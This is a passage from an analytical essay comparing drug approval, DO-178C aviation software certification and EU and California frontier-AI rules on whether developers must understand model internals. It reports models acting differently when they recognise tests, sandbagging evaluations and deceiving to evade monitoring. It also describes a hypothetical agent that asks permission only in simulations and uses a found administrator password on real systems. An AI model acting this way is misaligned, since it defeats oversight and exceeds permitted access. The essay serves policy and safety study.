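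This is a good reply, but it understates the value of looking inside a model. A trial that used the network to allocate beds would have exposed the problem by denying care to some patients with asthma. Caruana's team found it without harming anyone. Laboratory work similarly weeds out some bad drug candidates before any patient takes them.

Others distinguish tools that advise from tools that act. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review, finds a compelling case against autonomous black boxes in medicine, but not against every unexplainable medical AI system. A doctor can check a suggested diagnosis against the patient, but no one makes this check when a system acts alone.

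### How far the analogy reaches

London's argument is strong for a program that reads eye scans. It is weaker for a frontier model, for two main reasons.

A drug acts the same whether or not it is being tested, but patients and doctors may behave differently if they know who is taking it, so trials hide this from them. The FDA warns that a trial may not count if patients can often tell which treatment they are on and the result depends on effort, such as the distance they walk in six minutes. By that standard, a safety test that the model recognises as a test is poor evidence. Recognising a test has already affected a model's behaviour to some extent. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.7's internal representation of being tested, the model deceived more.

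Defenders of the analogy can answer that developers should disguise their tests better and monitor models in real use. Both would help, but developers cannot be sure that a disguise works on a capable model without some evidence from inside it, and monitoring comes too late if the first serious failure is catastrophic. Testing alone would also need a very large number of trials to show that such a failure is rare.

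The other difference is that a general-purpose model has no single indication. London's own proposal would limit each system to specific tasks on which its developers have validated it, much as a label limits a drug. People use a frontier model to write code, give medical advice and run other software, and no set of trials covers everything they might ask. Doctors also prescribe drugs for uses that FDA never approved, but they are trained professionals who answer for the choice, and the drug's dose and ingredients stay the same. A model's user may be anyone, and a developer can change the model or give it new tools.

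A developer could instead seek approval for one use at a time, such as summarising medical notes, and block the rest. The model would then be much more like a drug, provided the blocks work. A model is easier to withdraw than a drug if the company runs it on its own servers, because the company can switch it off for everyone at once. If the company has published the weights, it cannot recall them.

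The Animal Rule is the best precedent in drug law for people who want the law to require understanding of a model. Nobody can let a model help with a real biological attack to test its safeguards, just as nobody can gas volunteers to test an antidote. If some of the worst outcomes can't be tested, there is a case for also requiring some knowledge of mechanism. But FDA asks only for a mechanism that is "reasonably well-understood", which is much less than a complete account, and it still requires the animal studies.

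## Aircraft software: a rule that does look inside

Except where the Animal Rule applies, FDA accepts trial results in place of an explanation of how a drug works. Aviation regulators, by contrast, expect the developer of airliner software to explain why each line of code is there and to show that tests have exercised it. Of existing rules, this comes closest to requiring complete understanding of a product's internals.

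The main document is DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*. RTCA, a US body that writes aviation standards, publishes it jointly with EUROCAE, its European counterpart. According to RTCA's *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training*, the first version appeared in 1981 and the current one in 2011.

Like the bank guidance, DO-178C is not a regulation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) calls it "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of meeting the airworthiness rules. But a company that chooses it must follow it in all applicable respects. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes the same position in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), and accepts another method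 only if it approves it as equally safe. A bank can depart from SR 26-2 without permission, whereas an aircraft maker needs the regulator's approval before it can sell the aircraft for service.

### How the consequences of failure set the level

The aircraft maker first works out what would happen if the software failed. The worst effect determines the software level, and the company must meet every objective that DO-178C sets for that level.

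| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 71 |
| B | Serious or fatal injuries to some of those on board | 69 |
| C | A much smaller safety margin or a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 |
| D | Inconvenience, or slightly more work for the crew | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 |

The level depends on consequences, as a bank model's materiality largely does, not on how complicated the software is. For 30 of the 71 objectives at level A, someone other than the author must check the work. Bank supervisors want similar independence from effective challenge, but they do not list the items that need it.

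### Tracing requirements to code

Ground spoilers are panels on the wings that rise after landing, so that the aircraft's weight settles on its wheels and the brakes can grip. Suppose a company is writing the software that raises them on a new airliner. One requirement is that the spoilers must rise after touchdown, but only if the pilot has armed them. The engineers write a more detailed requirement that the spoilers rise if the pilot has armed them and either there is weight on the wheels or the wheels are spinning. A programmer writes a line of code for it, and a tester writes tests for it.

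The company records each of these links in both directions. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) explains that developers must trace every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to code. A reviewer who starts from the requirements can find a required function that nobody wrote, and one who starts from the code can find code that no requirement calls for, such as a routine left over from a test aircraft that opens the spoilers slightly in flight.

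### Structural coverage

The tests also come from the requirements, so a program could pass every test and still contain a function that nobody asked for. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains how the rules deal with this. After running the tests, the developer measures which parts of the code they exercised. This measurement is called structural coverage. The tutorial covers DO-178B, the previous version, but DO-178C uses the same three measures of structural coverage.

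Tests can miss code for four reasons. The tests may be inadequate or the requirements incomplete, in which case the developer adds what is missing. The code may be dead, meaning that a design mistake left it with no use, and the developer removes it. Or the code may be deactivated, for example because it serves a different version of the aircraft, and it can stay if the developer shows that nothing can switch it on by accident.

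Hayhurst and colleagues warn against writing tests by reading the code, even though it would be easier. A tester who does this tends to treat whatever the code outputs as correct and will not notice a requirement that the programmer forgot.

The amount of coverage required rises with the software level. Levels A to C need statement coverage, meaning the tests run every statement at least once. Levels A and B also need decision coverage, so every decision must come out both true and false. Decision coverage is still fairly weak. For the decision "A or B", a tester can get both outcomes by leaving B false and changing A, and those two tests would pass a program that ignored B.

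### Four tests for one decision

Level A software must also meet modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), the strictest of the three measures. The tests must show that each condition can change the outcome while the other conditions stay the same.

The spoiler rule has the form "A and (B or C)", where A means the pilot has armed the spoilers, B means there is weight on the wheels, and C means the wheels are spinning. With T for true and F for false, TTF means A and B are true and C is false. Four tests are enough.

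| Test | Situation | Do the spoilers rise? |
|---|---|---|
| TTF | Armed, weight on the wheels, wheels still | Yes |
| FTF | Not armed, weight on the wheels, wheels still | No |
| TFF | Armed, no weight, wheels still | No |
| TFT | Armed, no weight, wheels spinning | Yes |

In each of the following pairs, the two tests have different outcomes. TTF and FTF differ only in A, so arming matters. TTF and TFF differ only in B, so weight matters. TFT and TFF differ only in C, so wheel speed matters.

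Three conditions have only eight combinations, so testing them all is easy. MC/DC saves more work on longer decisions, because *n* conditions have 2ⁿ combinations but MC/DC usually needs a minimum of only *n* + 1 tests. Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce a count of the logic in five level A systems from 1995. Most expressions had a single condition, but two had at least 36. Testing every combination of 36 conditions at 100 tests a second would take almost 22 years, whereas MC/DC could need as few as 37 tests. Even so, Hayhurst and Veerhusen report in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that many developers who answered an industry survey called the requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant.

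MC/DC can expose a mistake that ordinary testing misses. In one example from the tutorial, the requirement is "A and (B xor C)", where "xor" means that exactly one of the two is true, but the programmer mistakenly writes "B and (B xor C)". All four tests written from the requirement pass, but the coverage analysis shows that they did not fully exercise the "xor" part of the code. The tester therefore goes back to the requirement to write the missing test, in which A and C are true and B is false. The output should be true, but the faulty program gives false.

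However, full coverage does not prove that the code is right. Suppose the spoiler programmer misplaces the brackets and writes "(A and B) or C". All four tests in the table still give the expected answers, and they also meet MC/DC for the faulty code. But the program would raise the spoilers whenever the wheels were spinning, even if the spoilers were not armed, and wheels keep spinning for a while after take-off. Replacing FTF with FFT would also give a valid set of four tests, and would catch the mistake. The best protection is the original requirement that the spoilers never rise unless armed, because a careful tester would use it to try every way of raising them unarmed.

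### Why a trained network breaks the scheme

Now suppose the company wants a neural network to find the runway in pictures from a camera on the aircraft's nose. The program that runs the network is short because it repeats the same few operations, and its main decision is whether to replace a negative total with zero. Processing a single picture uses every weight and will almost certainly produce both positive and negative totals, so the program takes both branches of that decision. The company could therefore report full MC/DC for a network with five million weights after running it on one picture, and it would have learned almost nothing about whether the network can find a runway.

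Coverage becomes useless here because it detects code that does not run, and in such a network everything runs. An unwanted behaviour comes from the same weights as the wanted behaviour, not from a separate routine that the tests failed to reach.

Tracing also fails. The requirement might be to find any paved runway within three kilometres in daylight. The company can trace the network as a whole to that requirement, but no individual weight has a requirement of its own. If the reviewer insisted on removing every weight without one, the company would have to remove the whole network. If she let the company cite the same requirement for all five million weights, the trace would be complete, but she would learn nothing from it.

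According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), such a system has no low-level design linking requirements to code, because the training process and the weights take the place of source code. The paper also quotes a report by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, which described the link between requirements and implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic". Both the paper and *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023) name non-determinism, where the same input can give different outputs, as part of the difficulty. Non-determinism seems to be the smaller problem for a runway detector, since a network with fixed weights will normally give the same answer to the same picture but still has no requirement behind each weight. It is a bigger problem for language models that choose each word partly at random.

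### Learning assurance in place of tracing

EASA worked with Daedalean on a runway detector, and *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* summarises their reports as recommending three separate checks. The first is that developers can trace the data to its origins and that the data covers the conditions in which the aircraft will use the system. The second is that the training is repeatable and settles on a stable result. The third is that the finished model meets its performance targets and operational guarantees. This approach keeps a traceability requirement but applies it to the training data instead of the weights, so EASA did not ask developers to reconstruct the missing links.

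This became what EASA calls learning assurance, which it developed in a series of concept papers. Issue 02 (March 2024) covers machine learning that assists people or cooperates with them. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists the evidence it has in mind, including requirements, robustness tests, monitoring after the system enters service, and controls on how developers select and label data. It acknowledges that a learned system's behaviour may be hard to describe fully by breaking requirements into smaller ones, as engineers do for conventional software.

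The evidence has to hold within a declared operational domain, meaning the conditions in which the company claims the system works. A runway detector's domain might cover three kinds of light, four kinds of weather, five runway surfaces and six ranges of distance, which makes 360 combinations. If the company has 50,000 pictures but none of a snow-covered gravel runway at dusk, it can collect some or remove that combination from the domain. Coverage now describes the situations in the data, and it is looser than MC/DC. A decision with three true-or-false conditions has exactly eight cases, whereas two pictures from the same combination of light, weather, surface and distance can still differ in many other ways. EASA funded a project called MLEAP, which studied how to judge whether data are complete and representative and whether a model generalises beyond them.

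Explainability is a separate theme. EASA describes it as the information that "users, organisations and authorities" need to understand a system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs, at a level that fits the context. A pilot on final approach might need only a warning that the detector's output is uncertain. An airline would need to know when its crews should ignore the system, and a certification engineer would need the assumptions behind the training data. These are all legal kinds of understanding, mostly known limitations and design rationale. A developer may offer the engineer a circuit, but EASA's description doesn't call for one.

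### The 2025 and 2026 proposals, and what they leave out

None of this is binding yet. In November 2025 EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, and opened a three-month consultation, as AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported. EASA presents the proposal as its response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A second proposal, due in 2026, is meant to apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. EASA's conference paper of September 2026 does not list this second proposal among the agency's recent work.

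EASA sorts AI systems by how much they leave to people, using a scale separate from software levels A to E. A Level 1 system assists a person, for example by outlining the runway on a screen. A Level 2 system acts under human oversight. A Level 3 system may act with little or no human intervention in real time. The 2025 proposal covers Levels 1 and 2. Avionics and Testing Innovations reports that the proposal excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

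The drone-industry site 120magl lists two further exclusions: systems that keep learning in use and systems whose failure could be catastrophic. If the second stays in the final rules, learning assurance will not apply to the functions that need level A software. Those are the functions for which DO-178C requires MC/DC, so the regulator would be keeping networks out of the functions where it requires the closest look inside the software. This would be a fairly strong precedent for limiting where people may use a model that nobody can explain, but not for banning the model, because an aircraft could still use the same network as an assistant in a less critical role.

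In June 2026 EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper for ten weeks of comment. The new issue adds reinforcement learning, AI that works with explicit symbols and rules, and Level 3 systems. An unsigned essay on the site mefby claims that the concept paper now covers language models too, but EASA's conference paper still groups them with the emerging technologies that the agency planned to discuss at an event that September.

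### A trace and a circuit

A trace and a circuit both link an internal part of a system to something the system does. Engineers record a trace while they build the software, based on what they intend each part to do, whereas researchers infer a circuit after training, from experiments on what a part appears to do.

A trace can therefore show that code is wrong. The line with B typed in place of A is a mistake because it doesn't match the requirement. Suppose a circuit analysis of the runway detector finds units that respond to the large numbers painted at the end of a runway, and disabling those units halves the detection rate. Nobody specified how the detector should recognise a runway, so the finding is not a fault by itself. The company has to decide whether relying on painted numbers is acceptable, and it would probably test the detector on unmarked runways and record the result as a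 limitation.

However, a trace only records what code is meant to do, so the mistyped line would still have had a valid trace to its requirement. A circuit that passes its tests is evidence of what the component actually does. Aviation engineers have to get that evidence by running the code.

The two also differ in how much they cover. The trace accounts for all the code. An aviation reviewer would have to treat the error nodes in Anthropic's attribution graphs as code without a requirement, which the developer must justify or remove. Removing parts of a network by default isn't safe, though, because a part that looks idle may take over when others are disabled, as the Backup Name Movers do in GPT-2 small.

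Hayhurst and colleagues point out that several programs can meet the same requirement. For example, a requirement to double a number can become "2 × y", "y + y" or "y ÷ 0.5". But the file describes the one program that the aircraft carries, and two reviewers who read it will see the same links. Mahale's experiment, by contrast, produced thousands of different circuits for one network.

EASA says in its 2026 paper that an AI-based tool may need no approval of its own if someone fully and independently checks its output. If a company relies on the output without such a check, the tool should qualify to a level that matches the risk. A company that put a circuit in its certification file would have to ask whether the software that found the circuit needs to qualify, and the disagreement among Mahale's analysts suggests that the software would have trouble doing so.

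### Understanding, or only disciplined process

A sceptic could describe DO-178C as large-scale paperwork. Its objectives concern plans, records, reviews and tests, and verification checks whether the developers are, as Hayhurst and colleagues put it, "building the system right", not whether they are building the right system. If the company had required weight on the wheels but forgotten wheel speed, its code could have a complete trace and full MC/DC, and the spoilers might still stay shut when the aircraft skims over water on a flooded runway. Nor does anyone have to understand the whole program, since one engineer can know why the spoiler logic looks as it does while another knows the brakes.

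I think this undersells the scheme. For any line of code, someone can find out which requirement it serves and which test would fail without it. A bank validator reviewing conceptual soundness gets that kind of answer about the main design choices, while DO-178C requires it for every line. The understanding is in the file and spread over many people, but it describes the internals, and an outsider can check it. It also lets the regulator say something about unintended functions. No researcher can yet do that for a large network, because nobody can list everything it can do.

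But this kind of understanding depends on people having written the software. Engineers can explain the code in the file because they had a reason for each line before they wrote it. With a trained network, EASA keeps the discipline of controlled data, repeatable training and declared limits, but drops the line-by-line account.

An aircraft maker can usually manage under a ban on neural networks in its most critical functions, because engineers know how to write spoiler logic by hand. Nobody knows how to write a general-purpose language model by hand, so if a rule required a trace for every part of one, its developer would have no other way to build it.

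## What the rules for frontier models ask developers to understand

Under European Union and California laws on frontier models, the developer mainly has to understand what its model can do and how much harm could follow. The developer assesses the dangers itself and reports the results to an authority, the public or both. No regulator in either place has to approve the model before its release, whereas regulators must approve an airliner's software before the aircraft enters service.

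### The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models

The AI Act has documentation duties for high-risk systems and separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The European Commission's *Article 53* gives the text as amended in July 2026. A provider must generally document the model's training, testing and evaluation results, including at least the contents listed in Annex XI. It must give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

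Article 53 also contains the word "understanding". Providers must give companies that want to build a general-purpose model into their own products enough information to have "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. This is the familiar duty to disclose known limitations. A recruitment firm that builds on a language model needs to know if the model loses track of details in long CVs, but the provider need not explain why.

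Neither duty applies to free and open-source models with public weights, unless they pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Article 55, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using protocols that reflect the state of the art, test them adversarially, and assess and mitigate systemic risks.

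### What a Model Report must justify

The details are in a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted for the Commission. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on systemic risk. The drafting chairs assumed that this part would be relevant to only 5 to 15 providers, but warned that the compute threshold might soon cover hundreds of models.

Signing the Code is voluntary. A provider that follows it can use it to show compliance with the Act, and any other provider must show the European Commission that it complies by another adequate means. The Commission states in a notice about its enforcement powers that most of the relevant providers have signed.

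A signatory commits to releasing a model only after determining that its systemic risks are acceptable. It must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. For each, it defines measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one that its model has not reached. It also adds a safety margin in case its tests missed something.

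It then sends the AI Office a Model Report, which must include:

- a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- how the company decided to go ahead, and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision
- the results of all relevant evaluations, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each
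- the safety measures and their limitations

This is close to a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The second item goes further than the bank validator's list of limitations because the provider must state in advance what would defeat its argument. Suppose a provider writes that the risk is acceptable because users can reach the model only through the provider's servers, where filters block dangerous requests. If someone steals the weights, that argument no longer holds, and the provider has to update the report.

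CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice. But the AI Office does not have to approve the report. The Office normally receives it by the time of the release, and a provider acting in good faith may send the full version up to 15 business days later if it supplies the justification straight away. By contrast, the FDA had Biogen's trial results before Tecfidera went on sale and could have refused to approve the drug.

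### Whether the Code requires anyone to look inside

None of the Code's measures mentions interpretability. Its examples of evaluation methods include question sets, red-teaming, simulations and human uplift studies, all of which examine what a model does. Human uplift studies measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous.

Some passages of the Code do concern the inside of the model. When identifying risks, signatories must consider many possible sources, including a "lack of appropriate model explainability or transparency", but they can still conclude that the risks are acceptable. Evaluators must also receive adequate access to the model, including its internal activity "as appropriate". A researcher would need access to internal activity for a circuit analysis, but the Code does not require evaluators to do one.

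The strongest argument for an implied duty to look inside a model comes from the standard for evaluations. Evaluations must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk that the model deceives its testers, for example by deliberately underperforming. The Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research and technology, beyond best practice. Anthropic used interpretability for this purpose in several releases in 2026, so the AI Office could argue that a provider that only runs tests doesn't meet the standard. The provider could answer that the Code's own examples for this purpose, such as extra computing time, better tools, fine-tuning and careful prompts, don't involve looking inside the model. The provider has the better argument today, but it would weaken if several developers adopted the same internal checks, even without any change to the Code.

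Such a check could affect a release. In a hypothetical case, a developer sets a tier at a 40% success rate on a set of difficult virology tasks. To leave a margin, it accepts the risk only if the model scores below 30%, and the model scores 24%. Researchers then suppress the model's internal representation of being tested, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.7, and the score rises to 34%. The developer's justification for accepting the risk no longer holds, although nobody has traced a circuit or knows how the model solves a virology problem. The internal check was useful because it made a measurement of behaviour more reliable.

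A circuit could meet the Code's standards of rigour fairly easily. The Code requires evaluations to be reproducible, meaning that other researchers get consistent results with the same data, methods and code. Two of Mahale's analysts who used identical settings would pass that test, even though analysts with different but defensible settings usually filed contradictory statements. The Code also mentions rerunning evaluations under varied conditions, which is closer to Mahale's approach, but this is only one way to show that a result is sound, and a provider may choose others.

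The requirement most favourable to mechanistic evidence applies only after a serious incident, when the provider's report must include a root cause analysis covering the model's outputs and the factors that contributed to them. A circuit could be good evidence here, because investigators would be asking about one behaviour on known inputs, the kind of question current methods handle best.

### Who decides what counts as a justification

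The provider chooses its own tiers and largely decides how to argue that they are adequate. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (2026), Martino Lena objects that value judgements can then be presented as technical method. Her first example comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. The model sometimes refused dangerous tasks when evaluators were trying to measure what it could do, and OpenAI counted those refusals as successes.

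The way refusals are counted can greatly change a model's score. Suppose a model completes 30 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails 50 and refuses 20. Its score is 50% if refusals count as successes and 30% if they count as failures. If a tier starts at 40%, the counting method determines whether the model reaches it. Martino Lena considers OpenAI's choice defensible, and it is the cautious one, but the card does not present it as a choice between overestimating and underestimating what the model can do.

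She proposes that the AI Office maintain a public taxonomy of the steps in a model's life at which developers make such judgements. Providers would record each decision, and the principles behind it, under the matching step, whereas today they mostly decide for themselves which choices to mention. The Office could then compare providers and challenge outliers, but it would not prescribe the answers.

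This would extend design rationale from the model to its evaluation, which seems a real improvement. The settings Mahale varied would belong on a similar list, since the scoring metric changed the analysts' statements more than any other setting. But disclosure alone doesn't correct a bad choice. A provider could disclose that it counts refusals as failures and keep doing so, unless the Office was willing to treat the resulting assessment as inadequate under the Act.

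### What the Commission can do since August 2026

The Commission's powers to enforce these duties took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require measures to reduce risk and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. It says it will first hold technical discussions with providers and use these powers only if those are not enough. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the power to demand information as the foundation of the system, since the AI Office cannot judge compliance without knowing what a model can do and how its developer trained it.

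Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to assess compliance when the information it has gathered is insufficient. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists the access this can involve, including the weights, the source code, and permission to inspect and modify the state of the system while using it. The Commission may ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and may require the provider to switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators did.

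This is more access than an outside researcher usually gets. With the weights, the Commission's experts could patch and ablate a frontier model much as Wang and colleagues did with GPT-2 small. The high-risk rules let an assessor examine the parameters only after every other reasonable way of checking has failed, while the regulation on general-purpose models requires only that the access suit the aims of the evaluation. So a European authority may now look for a circuit itself, although the provider has no duty to supply one.

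Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate". The implementing regulation also lets the Commission take urgent interim measures before it finishes an investigation, which can include preventing a release. These measures require an apparent infringement of the Act and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

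Failing to understand a model is not an infringement by itself, but it could lead to one. Article 55 requires the provider to assess systemic risks. A provider's researchers might report that the model seems to recognise the biological weapons tests, and that they can't tell whether its low scores reflect its real abilities. If the provider then released the model because of those scores, the Commission could argue that the provider had not assessed the risk. The provider could respond with evidence from disguised tests, fine-tuning or the model's internals, and any of these might be enough.

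### California: a developer bound by its own framework

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the EU's. The strictest duties apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

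A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The framework must explain how the company sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and reviews all this when it decides whether to release a model. The legislature let each company choose its own thresholds.

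A frontier developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a model. The report must list the model's intended uses and any restrictions on its use. A large developer must add summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Developers can put all of this in a system card. The required items summarize the model's known limitations and validated performance, and none of them concerns how the model computes.

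Under SB 53, California's Attorney General can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, for example if a large developer publishes no report, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Nobody can use the law to stop a release. Under the EU rules, a company with $20 billion in annual turnover could face a fine of up to $600 million.

Interpretability could still become enforceable through a company's duty to follow its own framework. If a company promises in its framework not to release a model until a separate team has searched it for features linked to deception, skipping the search breaks California law. But the company may also change its framework, and it has 30 days to publish the new version with its reasons. It could drop the promise, release the model without the search and only then publish its explanation. The law also gives companies a reason to promise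 little, since they can be penalised for breaking any commitment they write down.

Under SB 53, a developer must tell the state within 15 days of discovering that a model has deceived it to get around controls or monitoring. This applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Internal monitoring of the kind Anthropic has described would make such discoveries more likely. The law does not require developers to look for this deception, and a developer that does no such monitoring discovers and reports less of it.

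The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith. The ban would apply to a claim that interpretability research had found no dangerous mechanisms in a model. The exception would probably protect a company whose analysts used accepted methods, even if a second team would have found a different circuit.

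### How the state laws are working

An analysis for the California Assembly called SB 53 "much narrower" than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and described SB 53's approach as very light-touch. In January 2026, Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* scored SB 53 against ten principles for governing AI, such as safety and accountability, and found that it matched them only partially or vaguely. It also questioned whether disclosure is enough to address catastrophic risk.

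*Trust but Verify* (2026), by Scott Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is more favourable. It describes a dilemma in which governments may entrench bad rules if they act early or leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Developers, who have most of the expertise, design and disclose their own safeguards, and public bodies check their claims. The report concludes that California still has to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Some people who worked on the report have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives the incident reports.

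There is little public evidence yet on how well the checking works. From January 2027, that office must publish an anonymised annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. Until then, outsiders can read what developers publish but cannot compare it with what went wrong.

Singer and colleagues report that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. An earlier draft of New York's law, the RAISE Act, barred developers from releasing unreasonably risky models. Such a bar would be based on risk, so a developer could defend a release with test results and a description of its safeguards, and a prosecutor could challenge the release without knowing anything about the model's mechanism.

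Illinois's SB 315 deals with audits, which can establish whether a developer followed its own framework. California leaves this to whistleblowers and the Attorney General. An auditor would examine the model's internals only if the framework mentioned them.

### The federal review with secret criteria

In June 2026 President Trump issued Executive Order 14409. According to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* (De Mooy, 2026), the order told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a process in which developers give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary because a president cannot create a licensing system without a statute. The White House has said it will keep the framework secret.

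De Mooy accepts that a security review before release is reasonable in principle. She objects that a developer cannot know in advance whether its model will need a review, when the 30 days start, what happens when they end, or how to challenge the result. She points to export controls, where the government has long published thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, while keeping its assessment methods classified. She wants a fixed maximum review period, release by default when it ends, and a written reason for every decision.

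Because the process is secret, outsiders cannot tell what the reviewers need to understand. The reviewers may test only whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. They may also examine its internals, which would be sensible for people trained to look for hidden functions in software. A developer would therefore not know whether a circuit could satisfy them.

De Mooy reports that an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days in the summer of 2026, without warning to the businesses that relied on them. The order affected users far more directly than anything in SB 53, and the government published no criteria for it either.

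The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary, so a company that signed it would not break the law merely by releasing a model in breach of its terms.

### Which rules can stop a release

| Rule | What can stop a release | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The signatory's own commitment | It has not found the risks acceptable |
| EU AI Act | An urgent order from the Commission | Risk of serious damage and an apparent infringement |
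| California's SB 53 | Nothing; penalties may follow | Missing or misleading documents, unreported incidents, breach of the developer's framework |
| Executive Order 14409 | The developer's agreement to wait up to 30 days | Secret |
| US export controls | A government order | No published criteria in Anthropic's case |

Neither the EU rules nor SB 53 requires developers to explain a model's internal computation before releasing it. The New York and Illinois laws probably don't either, if they follow California's closely. Reviewers in the secret federal review might look for such an explanation, but developers can decline to take part.

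The EU rules seem to let a provider justify a risk as acceptable without knowing how its model works. Some people would reply that no provider can honestly do so, and that the rules therefore require this knowledge indirectly, but that seems too strict a reading of "justify". The Code's safety margin allows for uncertainty about what a model can do and how well the tests measure it. A provider can respond to that uncertainty with a wider margin, a limited release or stronger safeguards, much as a bank can cap the size of its loans while it checks a new model.

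GPT-6 Astra's release is a better guide to what developers think they are allowed to do. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor that text for signs of trouble. As Martino Lena recounts, OpenAI reported that monitoring Astra's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. It released the model anyway, relying mainly on the model's underlying alignment, and said it would not accept any further loss in its ability to monitor reasoning. The Code gives reasoning that has become less legible to humans as an example of what a provider should report to the AI Office, but does not treat it as a reason to withhold the model.

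## What a condition on releasing a frontier model could borrow

A legislator who wanted to add a condition about understanding to the laws on frontier models could borrow one of the four legal kinds of understanding, use laboratory methods, or combine them. The choice depends on which failures the condition has to catch. The hardest failure to catch is a model behaving well in tests but differently in use.

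### What developers can produce, and who could check it

The table separates detecting an internal state, such as a model's representation of being tested, from tracing a circuit, because detection is much easier.

| Kind of understanding | Can a developer produce it for a frontier model today? | Who could check it? | Failures it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design rationale | Yes, for the choices its staff made | An auditor with access to records and staff | Behaviour that training produced and nobody intended |
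| Reasons for a decision | Partly; logs show actions, but the model's own explanation may be wrong | The person affected, or an investigator with the logs | Failures that nobody has noticed |
| Known limitations | Yes, for those it has found | Customers and researchers who try the model | Limitations that nobody has found |
| Validated performance | Yes for a stated use, but not for every use | Independent testers | Rare failures, and failures that stop when the model recognises a test |
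| Detection of a named internal state | Yes, for some states | Specialists with access to the model's internals | States that nobody looked for or that the detector mislabels |
| Circuit | Only in part, for single behaviours | The same specialists, who may find a different circuit | Other behaviours, and the same behaviour on other inputs |

Outsiders can check the legal kinds of understanding more easily, because most interpretability methods need direct access to a model's weights and internal activity, as *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* points out.

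### One model, examined in each way

Suppose a developer sells a model that looks after companies' computer systems. The model should stop and ask when it lacks permission for a step. The developer trained it in simulated offices and penalised it whenever it used a password it had merely come across. Those offices all had short file histories and invented staff names, and the model learned to stop and ask only in places that look like a simulation. When a real company asks it to repair a failed backup, it finds an administrator's password in an old file and uses it. It does something like this in one of every 1,000 real tasks.

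The design rationale would show that every penalty came from a simulated office. A careful auditor might ask whether what the model learned carries over to real offices, much as the bank validator noticed that her data left out refused applicants. But the auditor couldn't answer that question from the file. If the model had learned to avoid the penalized behavior only in simulated offices, the file wouldn't record it, because nobody chose that result.

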